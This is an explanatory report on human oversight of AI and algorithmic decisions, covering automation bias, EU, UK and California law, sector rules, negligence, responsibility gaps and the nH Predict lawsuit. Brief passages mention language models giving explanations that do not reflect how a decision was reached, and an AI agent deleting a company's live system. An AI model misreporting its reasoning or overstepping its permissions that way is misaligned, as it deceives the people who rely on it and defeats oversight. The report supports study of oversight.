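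A regulator can't easily tell from outcomes alone how much a person relied on a score. A loan officer who refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores may be copying the score, or she may have read every file and agreed with it. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated when people agree with the algorithm too often. But a perfect reviewer of a tool that is right 99% of the time would also agree with it 99% of the time. If she overrode another 4% of its answers to look independent, she would replace 40 right answers in every 1,000 with wrong ones. A regulator could learn more from how long a reviewer spends on each file and how many planted errors she catches.

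### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

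The Act also allows organisations to automate more decisions than before, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For most decisions, the test therefore determines whether someone is entitled to these safeguards, not whether the organisation may automate the decision.

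The Act doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful. Green found three elements in earlier policies and guidance that used the word "meaningful": the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information rather than depending on its output. A recruiter with 15 seconds per candidate may have full authority to overrule a ranking but no time to read the applications.

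It also matters which decision the person takes part in. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully interviews the other 100. Her involvement is meaningful for the people she interviews, but not for the other 900 unless she or a colleague also reviews their rejections.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act has separate oversight duties for high-risk systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. They include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

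| What the provider must enable overseers to do (Article 14) | What the deployer must do (Article 26) |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Interpret its output correctly | Give them the necessary support |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions |
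| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Suspend use and report the problem if the system may pose a serious risk |
| Stop the system safely | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

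For the head-scan tool, the manufacturer would have to tell the hospital about known weaknesses, such as poor accuracy after brain surgery, and build in a way to override a flag. The hospital would have to choose radiologists who can use that information and give them enough support. If the override button works but the department punishes radiologists for every delay, the manufacturer may have met its obligations while the hospital has not.

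#### A duty to enable awareness

According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They think it assigns the duty to the wrong party, the provider, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also cause automation bias. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, but they argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control.

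Providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, a warning about a discriminatory AI made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they read as requiring someone to check whether the measures work.

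Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk of overcorrection. The Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider may find it safer to design a system that encourages people to reject its output. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences when reviewers reject correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some human error to keep humans in charge of decisions.

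#### How could anyone prove a violation?

A single failure rarely proves automation bias. If a radiologist accepts an AI tool's false all-clear and misses a bleed, she may have relied on the tool too much, or the bleed may have been too faint for most radiologists to see. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine her training and the time stamps in the system's logs. If she had signed off dozens of scans within a few seconds each, that would be better evidence of automation bias than one mistake.

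Sometimes people disagree about what the right output was. Suppose a provider of hiring software says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard. But the employer might reasonably disagree, because selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. It is then unclear whether an overseer who accepts the list has made an error.

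The AI Act therefore mainly requires competence. The word "effectively" in Article 14 suggests that oversight must achieve a result, but the Act sets no minimum share of AI errors that the human must catch and doesn't expressly require testing the human and the AI together. Technical standards could fill this gap, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

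### California's law on firing decisions

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. Before the bill passed, the office of its author, Sen. McNerney, said it would be the first such law in the United States.

Under a second rule, an employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may use evidence such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that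 it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for frequent absences. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to discipline him.

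A reviewer who follows the law could still miss this mistake, because the law also lets her corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. She could look at the timecards, confirm that he was absent on those days and approve the dismissal without opening the file that records his leave. The law also sets no qualifications for her. It is stricter than a rule that only requires a human to be present, because it specifies what the reviewer must do and what happens if she disagrees, but it doesn't measure whether reviewers catch errors.

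The law doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so an employer might claim that a score was only one factor among several. But in legal proceedings over the review rules, once someone shows that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and claimants can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

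Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to notification duties for "even the most innocuous tools". The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The narrower SB 947 gives no right of review to job applicants whom software rejects.

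### Who decides and who can stop the system in critical sectors

General laws have to cover everything from loan applications to school admissions, so they can't say much about how quickly a person must act or what she must know. Rules for particular sectors are more specific:

| Setting | Who decides | Time available | What qualifies them | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical care (California) | A licensed professional | Minutes to days | A professional licence | The clinician can disregard its advice |
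| Denial of insured care (California) | A doctor or other licensed professional | Days, or less in urgent cases | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | The reviewer can refuse to deny care |
| Airline flight (US) | The captain | Seconds to hours | A licence, training on the aircraft type and regular checks | Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot |
| Automated trading (EU) | Software, within limits that the firm sets | Fractions of a second per order | Training in the trading systems and rules | Staff can cancel all open orders |
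| Nuclear plant (US) | Licensed operators, with automatic emergency shutdown | Seconds to hours | A licence and regular retesting | Operators can shut down the reactor, and it can shut itself down |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | Commanders and operators decide on use; the weapon may select targets | Seconds to much longer | Training on the weapon | Trained operators, to the extent that the design and connection allow |

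#### Doctors and insurers

California's AB 1979, signed the same day as SB 947, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. An AI system may advise a doctor but not decide for her. The law's test of competence is general, since a licence shows that a doctor can practise medicine but not that she can spot a particular tool's errors.

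Under an earlier California law, SB 1120, a health insurer may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary only if a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue makes the decision. The law doesn't require the same review before an insurer approves care. This makes sense if a wrongful denial does more harm than an unnecessary approval.

A reviewer can be licensed and still lack the time to disagree. A doctor who receives 600 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so she can hardly consider each patient's circumstances as the law intends.

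#### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot to test whether an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a clinician's approval. The pilot excludes some riskier drugs, such as controlled painkillers. Doctors are in the loop for the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, reviewing and approving each one. The system can then renew that class by itself, and doctors are over the loop, auditing samples of its renewals.

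The initial review comes closer than a licence to measuring results, but 250 cases can't rule out uncommon errors. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 typical renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence (solving (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*). At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 mistakes. Many might be harmless, but a renewal can be dangerous if the patient has since become pregnant or developed kidney disease. Few of the first 250 patients may have had such a change.

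#### Pilots

US rules make the captain the final authority on the operation of an aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break other flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. Airliners need at least two pilots, and each must have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot. The captain has far more authority than an employee who needs a manager's permission to overrule an algorithm's score.

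Even so, pilots don't always have full control over the aircraft. Airbus has traditionally designed its flight computers to block some dangerous commands, such as an attempt to bank too steeply, while Boeing has tended to let pilots override such limits. Either design can meet safety rules. Final authority over the flight doesn't have to include the power to override every automatic function, especially where a human mistake could cause a crash before anyone corrects it.

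#### Traders

Nobody can approve each order from a program that trades in fractions of a second. EU rules therefore require firms to test their trading algorithms, block orders that exceed set limits on price or size, and monitor trading in real time. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and the firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately with a "kill" function.

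Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second. If the alert takes five seconds and a trader needs ten more to stop the program, the program will have sent 15,000 orders. The kill function can limit further damage, but it can't reverse completed trades. Limits that block bad orders before they reach the market therefore protect the firm more than the trader's reaction does.

A law-firm article on Mondaq states that regulators and the public will hold financial firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use. It also warns that a human in the loop can't make up for a badly designed system, and that staff are less likely to step in when they feel no ownership of the system.

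#### Reactor operators

US rules have long required a licensed operator to be at the controls of a working commercial reactor. Operators retrain in cycles of no more than two years and take an operating test every year, so they must demonstrate current skill as well as past qualifications. The reactor must also be able to shut itself down when it approaches unsafe conditions, which matches Bainbridge's advice that automation should respond to failures that develop too quickly for people to handle.

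The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also looks for evidence that people can do the job with the equipment they will have. Its guidance for reviewing new control rooms calls for tests in which crews handle realistic accidents on a simulator. If operators misread a display, the plant's designers can change it before anyone relies on it. Nuclear power probably comes closer than the other civilian sectors covered here to requiring proof that oversight works.

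#### Autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, which then selects and attacks individual targets by itself.

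The directive requires realistic testing, operator training, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, where operators may have only seconds to act. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

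U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires competent operators and evidence from tests, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so two commanders could follow the directive and leave very different decisions to a weapon. The directive is departmental policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI in early 2026 still cited the 2023 version.

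### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that many governments have made human oversight a condition for using algorithms without checking whether people can provide it. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on algorithms in the public sector:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid the restriction |
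| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The conditions either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet |

As an example of misplaced trust, he cites London police officers who thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States erred in the other direction, often detaining defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

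Green also objects that oversight rules can make a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning contradictory because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

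Oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks even flawless checking would not justify some uses of facial recognition, because an accurate system could still enable unjust surveillance.

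#### Justify the tool first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. It would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the tool is. If not, it would consider how far the tool can be trusted and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
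|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely the algorithm | A person by default; add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | A person by default; add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | A person alone |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use the tool. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep checking how staff respond to the tool.

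A welfare office that wants to use an AI tool to flag suspicious claims, for example, could test its caseworkers on 200 old claims with known outcomes, including some that are wrongly flagged. If the caseworkers approved most of the wrong flags, the office could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the arrangement and test it again, or drop the tool.

### How defenders of oversight rules reply

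Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad to fit some of the later evidence. The kidney specialists studied by Bentegeac and colleagues almost never gave up a correct diagnosis after a bad suggestion from GPT-5, and Green acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline overrode many errors. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. People can catch a machine's errors in some settings but not others, which supports Green's demand for local tests more than his general pessimism.

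Human review also serves purposes that an accuracy test can miss. Someone who contests a decision can supply facts the software never had, such as that a debt belonged to another person with the same name, so the reviewer has new evidence and isn't just second-guessing a score. The reviewer can also give the person a hearing, which may be worth having even if the decision stays the same. Green replies that such review usually comes after the harm and depends on people knowing their rights and having the means to use them. An agency could reduce that burden by having staff contact people before a harmful decision takes effect.

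Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis and agrees that agencies need to justify their tools with evidence. But he argues that institutions can be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, as democracies already do with elections, juries and courts. His proposals include rotating auditors so they don't become dependent on one client, dividing powers between oversight bodies, making their work transparent, and letting affected people challenge decisions in court. He also warns that tests can create false certainty where people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

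These safeguards can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but may leave just as she has learned how a system fails. Laux therefore suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. His principles come mainly from democratic theory, so an agency would still need to check whether they help its own reviewers.

#### Why two reviewers, and not three?

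Laux also recommends group decisions in some cases. The AI Act already requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control. Laux doubts that pooling just two people's judgments will improve accuracy, and suggests adding a third person if accuracy is the aim.

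The better number depends on which error matters more. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent:

| Rule | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two people must both confirm | 4% | 36% |
| A majority of three decides | 10% | 10% |

Three reviewers make fewer mistakes if true and false matches are equally common. But if a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, requiring two people to agree gives better protection. The benefit shrinks if both misread the same blurred image, or if the second reviewer is less careful because a colleague has already confirmed the match. The Act requires them to verify the match separately, which should help keep the second reviewer careful but not prevent both from misreading the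 image.

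## Who answers for harm, and what duty of care demands

Even two careful reviewers will sometimes confirm a false match, and police may then arrest an innocent person. That person may want compensation, an explanation or a penalty for whoever was careless. A civil court decides legal liability and can order someone to pay for the harm. A professional regulator can discipline a licensed person for poor conduct, even if nobody suffered harm. Whoever made the decision must explain it, even if it was right. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, also distinguishes between legal liability, professional accountability, a hospital's own governance and oversight by regulators in clinical AI.

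### Negligence in four steps

Patients who sue over careless treatment usually claim negligence. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, they have to prove that the other side owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by falling below a reasonable standard, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates for this kind of damage. The four steps could apply as follows to a patient whose brain bleed goes untreated after a head scan:

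| | Radiologist accepts a false all-clear | Radiologist overrides a correct flag | Hospital sets the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | She owes care to the patient whose scan she reads | She owes the same care | It owes patients competent staff and a safe system of work |
| Breach | A competent radiologist would have examined the images and seen the bleed | She dismissed the flag without a reasonable check | It should have known that the pace was too fast for careful checks |
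| Causation | A proper reading would probably have led to treatment in time | Following up the flag would probably have done so | At a reasonable pace, she would probably have caught this bleed |
| Damage | Brain damage or death that treatment would have prevented | The same | The same |

The radiologist who accepted the all-clear can't defend herself just by saying she followed the tool. She signed the diagnosis, so a court would compare her with a competent radiologist looking at the same images. As with proving automation bias under the AI Act, the outcome could depend on how faint the bleed was and how long she had the scan open.

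The radiologist who overrode the flag hasn't necessarily breached her duty either, even though the tool was right. That depends on whether her decision was reasonable when she made it. If nine in ten of the tool's flags are false alarms and she compared the flagged scan with an earlier one, many competent colleagues might also have dismissed the flag. As tools improve, most radiologists may come to order a second scan whenever a certain tool raises a flag, and a court may then treat that as the standard of care.

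A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. It can also be negligent in its own right, but a single patient may struggle to prove that the workload caused the harm. Take the hospital whose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors at 20 diagnoses an hour and 60% at 40 an hour. Of every 100 errors, they would miss 20 at the slower pace and 40 at the faster one. If they would miss the same 20 at either pace, the faster pace accounts for half of the 40 misses. Courts commonly require proof that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, and exactly half is just short of that. If reviewers caught 90% at the slower pace, the faster pace would account for 30 of the 40 misses, and the claim could succeed.

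Courts may also want evidence about the particular patient instead of averages, and some compensate people for losing a chance of recovery. But a hospital could still harm many patients without any of them being able to prove it. Suppose it makes 100,000 AI diagnoses a year, 1% are wrong, and human review catches 80% of the errors at a slower pace but 60% at a faster one. The faster pace would raise the number of missed errors from 200 to 400. Since half of those 400 would have been missed anyway, no patient could show that the pace had probably caused theirs. The threat of negligence claims may therefore give the hospital too little reason to slow down.

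### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A jury that knows the patient had a bleed may find it hard to judge the radiologist's decision by what she knew at the time. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects this judgment in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 US adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and varied what participants learned about an AI tool. In the brain-bleed case, the shares who sided with the patient were roughly:

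| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and how often its flags are false alarms | 49% |

The pattern in the cancer case was similar but weaker. Participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. But the comparison suggests that radiologists look more careless when they disagree with an AI that turns out to be right.

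This gives her a reason to defer to flags she doesn't believe. Suppose she thinks a flagged spot has a 2% chance of being a bleed. If she orders another scan for every such spot, she will order 49 needless scans for each bleed she finds. That may be worthwhile when a missed bleed can kill. But she may order them mainly to protect herself, since patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan.

The experiment gives the radiologist much less reason to defer to an all-clear than to a flag, because jurors treated her about the same when the AI had also missed the bleed as when she had used no AI. It also suggests that hospitals can help by measuring and recording how often their tools raise false alarms, so that they can show a jury why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag.

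### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Regulators can act before a careless mistake does any harm. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases in which lawyers cited court decisions that didn't exist. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister cited five invented decisions on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI to draft the document, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or included false citations deliberately. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client did with AI tools.

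The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. They referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. They also found the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt of court proceedings, but decided against them, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her supervision. They told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had.

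Checking is much easier for lawyers than for radiologists. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists, so it's reasonable to expect lawyers to check every citation. A radiologist can't look up whether a faint shadow is a bleed. If her regulator were as strict as the High Court was with the lawyers, it would punish her for mistakes that careful checking can't prevent.

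### What a person adds besides accuracy

The judges could refer these lawyers to a regulator because each held a licence that the regulator could revoke. The possibility of a sanction gives a person a reason to take care and gives the public someone to hold to account. This is one argument for having a person decide even when an AI would be more accurate.

People can also give reasons, hear appeals and use discretion. A loan officer can tell an applicant that she refused his loan because his income was too irregular, and he can reply that he has just signed a two-year contract. If the bank's rules don't cover that situation, she can consider what the rules are meant to achieve and make an exception. A language model can also write a plausible explanation for a refusal, but that explanation may not describe what led to the decision.

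A person can explain a decision, hear an appeal and be held accountable only if the organisation allows it. A loan officer can't explain a score if she doesn't know how it was calculated. Appealing to her is pointless if she isn't allowed to change the result, and no regulator can sanction her if her employer hides who made the decision.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the harm they do. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them controls what it does. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap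 in responsibility.

One reply is that somebody still chose to use an unpredictable machine. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply this argument to AI agents. Before an agent deletes a company's live system, people have set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use, and calling the agent "autonomous" hides their choices. Medsker and Virmani still think courts will struggle to connect a breach of duty to an injury, because no one person controls the whole chain of events and agents act faster than people can intervene. If so, there are people responsible for the harm, but an injured person may be unable to prove who they are.

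Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed that designers prevent the gap by keeping systems under "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and her own moral responsibility for its effects.

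Software that reorders a hospital's queue of head scans meets the tracking condition if urgent patients move up the queue, but not if the order mostly depends on which scanner took the images. It meets the tracing condition if the safety officer who approved it knows what kinds of bleed it misses and accepts that she must answer for the result. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each change to the queue, so by this standard a system can be under meaningful human control without a human in the loop. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" does not provide such control. But both conditions can be met to different degrees, and a court would still have to decide how much control is enough.

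Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people may blame whoever was nearest to a failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Only the test driver faced criminal charges, but she had also neglected her task of watching the road.

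Attempts to close a responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone. A hospital might name a clinician to oversee each AI tool so that investigators can always trace a failure to someone. If she can't suspend the tool or see its error rates, the hospital has named someone to blame without giving her control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires the overseer to understand the system, but the clinician also needs the time and power to act on that understanding.

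### When the product shares the blame

A civil court can divide blame rather than put it all on one person. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

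The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the system's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

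The driver bore most of the fault, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay a large sum for its part in the crash. The outcome differed from the one in Tempe partly because prosecutors there had to decide whether to charge each party with a crime, while a civil jury could weigh the driver's contribution against the company's. Other juries may divide the fault differently. Tesla said it would appeal, and two California juries had found in its favour in Autopilot cases in 2023.

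#### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely.

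The directive also covers defects that a maker introduces through a software update. For example, a maker could be liable if an update made a diagnostic tool more accurate overall but so unreliable for elderly patients that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

A software maker can't reduce what it owes a patient by showing that a third party, such as a radiologist, also made a mistake. It can try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or the hospital afterwards. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out how to divide the blame between the software and its reviewer.

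The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan. It also doesn't make a hospital liable for using a sound product with too few staff, so patients would still need to prove negligence or rely on national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but Medsker and Virmani point out that it has abandoned that proposal.

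### The nH Predict lawsuit

Patients are suing UnitedHealth Group because they say an algorithm decided their claims, even though the company had promised its customers that people would. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide US public health benefits, mostly to people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home care for several insurers and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need to stay.

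A 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, reported that nH Predict searches a database of 6 million patients for similar people, based on details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. nH Predict's six-page report includes an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for care. Two days later, on day 17, her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars.

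#### Who signed the denials

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of human review. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't deny one. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

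Walter's case conflicts with that description of how the doctors work, but it isn't evidence of what happened to UnitedHealthcare's customers. It dates from June 2019 and involved another insurer, Security Health Plan, while naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019.

The evidence from a UnitedHealthcare case is harder to interpret. Dolores Millam entered a nursing home with a broken leg on August 3, 2020, and nH Predict estimated that she would stay 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted discharge date, she received notice that payment had ended, although her own doctor had told her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The company's lawyers say that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews. The timing would fit a reviewing doctor who copied the estimate, but also one who decided independently in a review that the estimate had helped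 to schedule.

Even if the doctors ignore the estimate, it can affect the outcome by determining when they review a case. A patient reviewed on day 15 may lose coverage that day, but she might have stayed until day 25 if nobody had reviewed her case before then. A rule that only doctors may deny care doesn't control when reviews happen.

Millam's appeals show the value and limits of a human hearing. She lost her first two appeals, to her insurer and an outside reviewer. By the time she reached a judge, she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. The judge ruled that she had still needed the care and that her treatment should be paid for in full.

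#### Targets for staying close to the estimate

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's medical reviewers still deferred to the algorithm. Employees who did not keep to the projections risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' entry on the series, *Denied by AI*.

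The 1% target applied to stays overall, so an individual patient could stay longer than predicted. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 15 days, for a total of 300 days. A 1% margin allows her 3 extra days. If one patient needs 10 more days than predicted, the other 19 have to leave a combined 7 days early for her to meet the target. She may start referring more patients to the medical directors even though nobody has ordered her to deny care.

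A target that penalizes a coordinator for departing from the estimate also undermines the case for giving her discretion. She is useful because she can see that a patient lives alone or has developed an infection, which an estimate based on similar patients may not reflect. The target discourages her from using that knowledge.

#### What the court has to decide

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports. The insurer had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can examine whether the company kept that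 promise without ruling on whether any patient medically needed more care.

The remaining claims are therefore about the contract, not negligence or the accuracy of nH Predict. If the plaintiffs win, an insurer could break its contract by letting even an accurate algorithm make decisions that the insurer had promised people would make. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra premium that customers paid for a review process they say they did not get.

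The 90% error rate that social media posts about the lawsuit often attribute to nH Predict is the approximate share of appeals that patients allegedly won. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of health insurers, traces the figure to the complaint, which also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals. The figure doesn't measure the error rate of the algorithm, or even of the denials as a whole, because the other 998 denials may have been right or wrong and people with stronger cases may be more likely to appeal.

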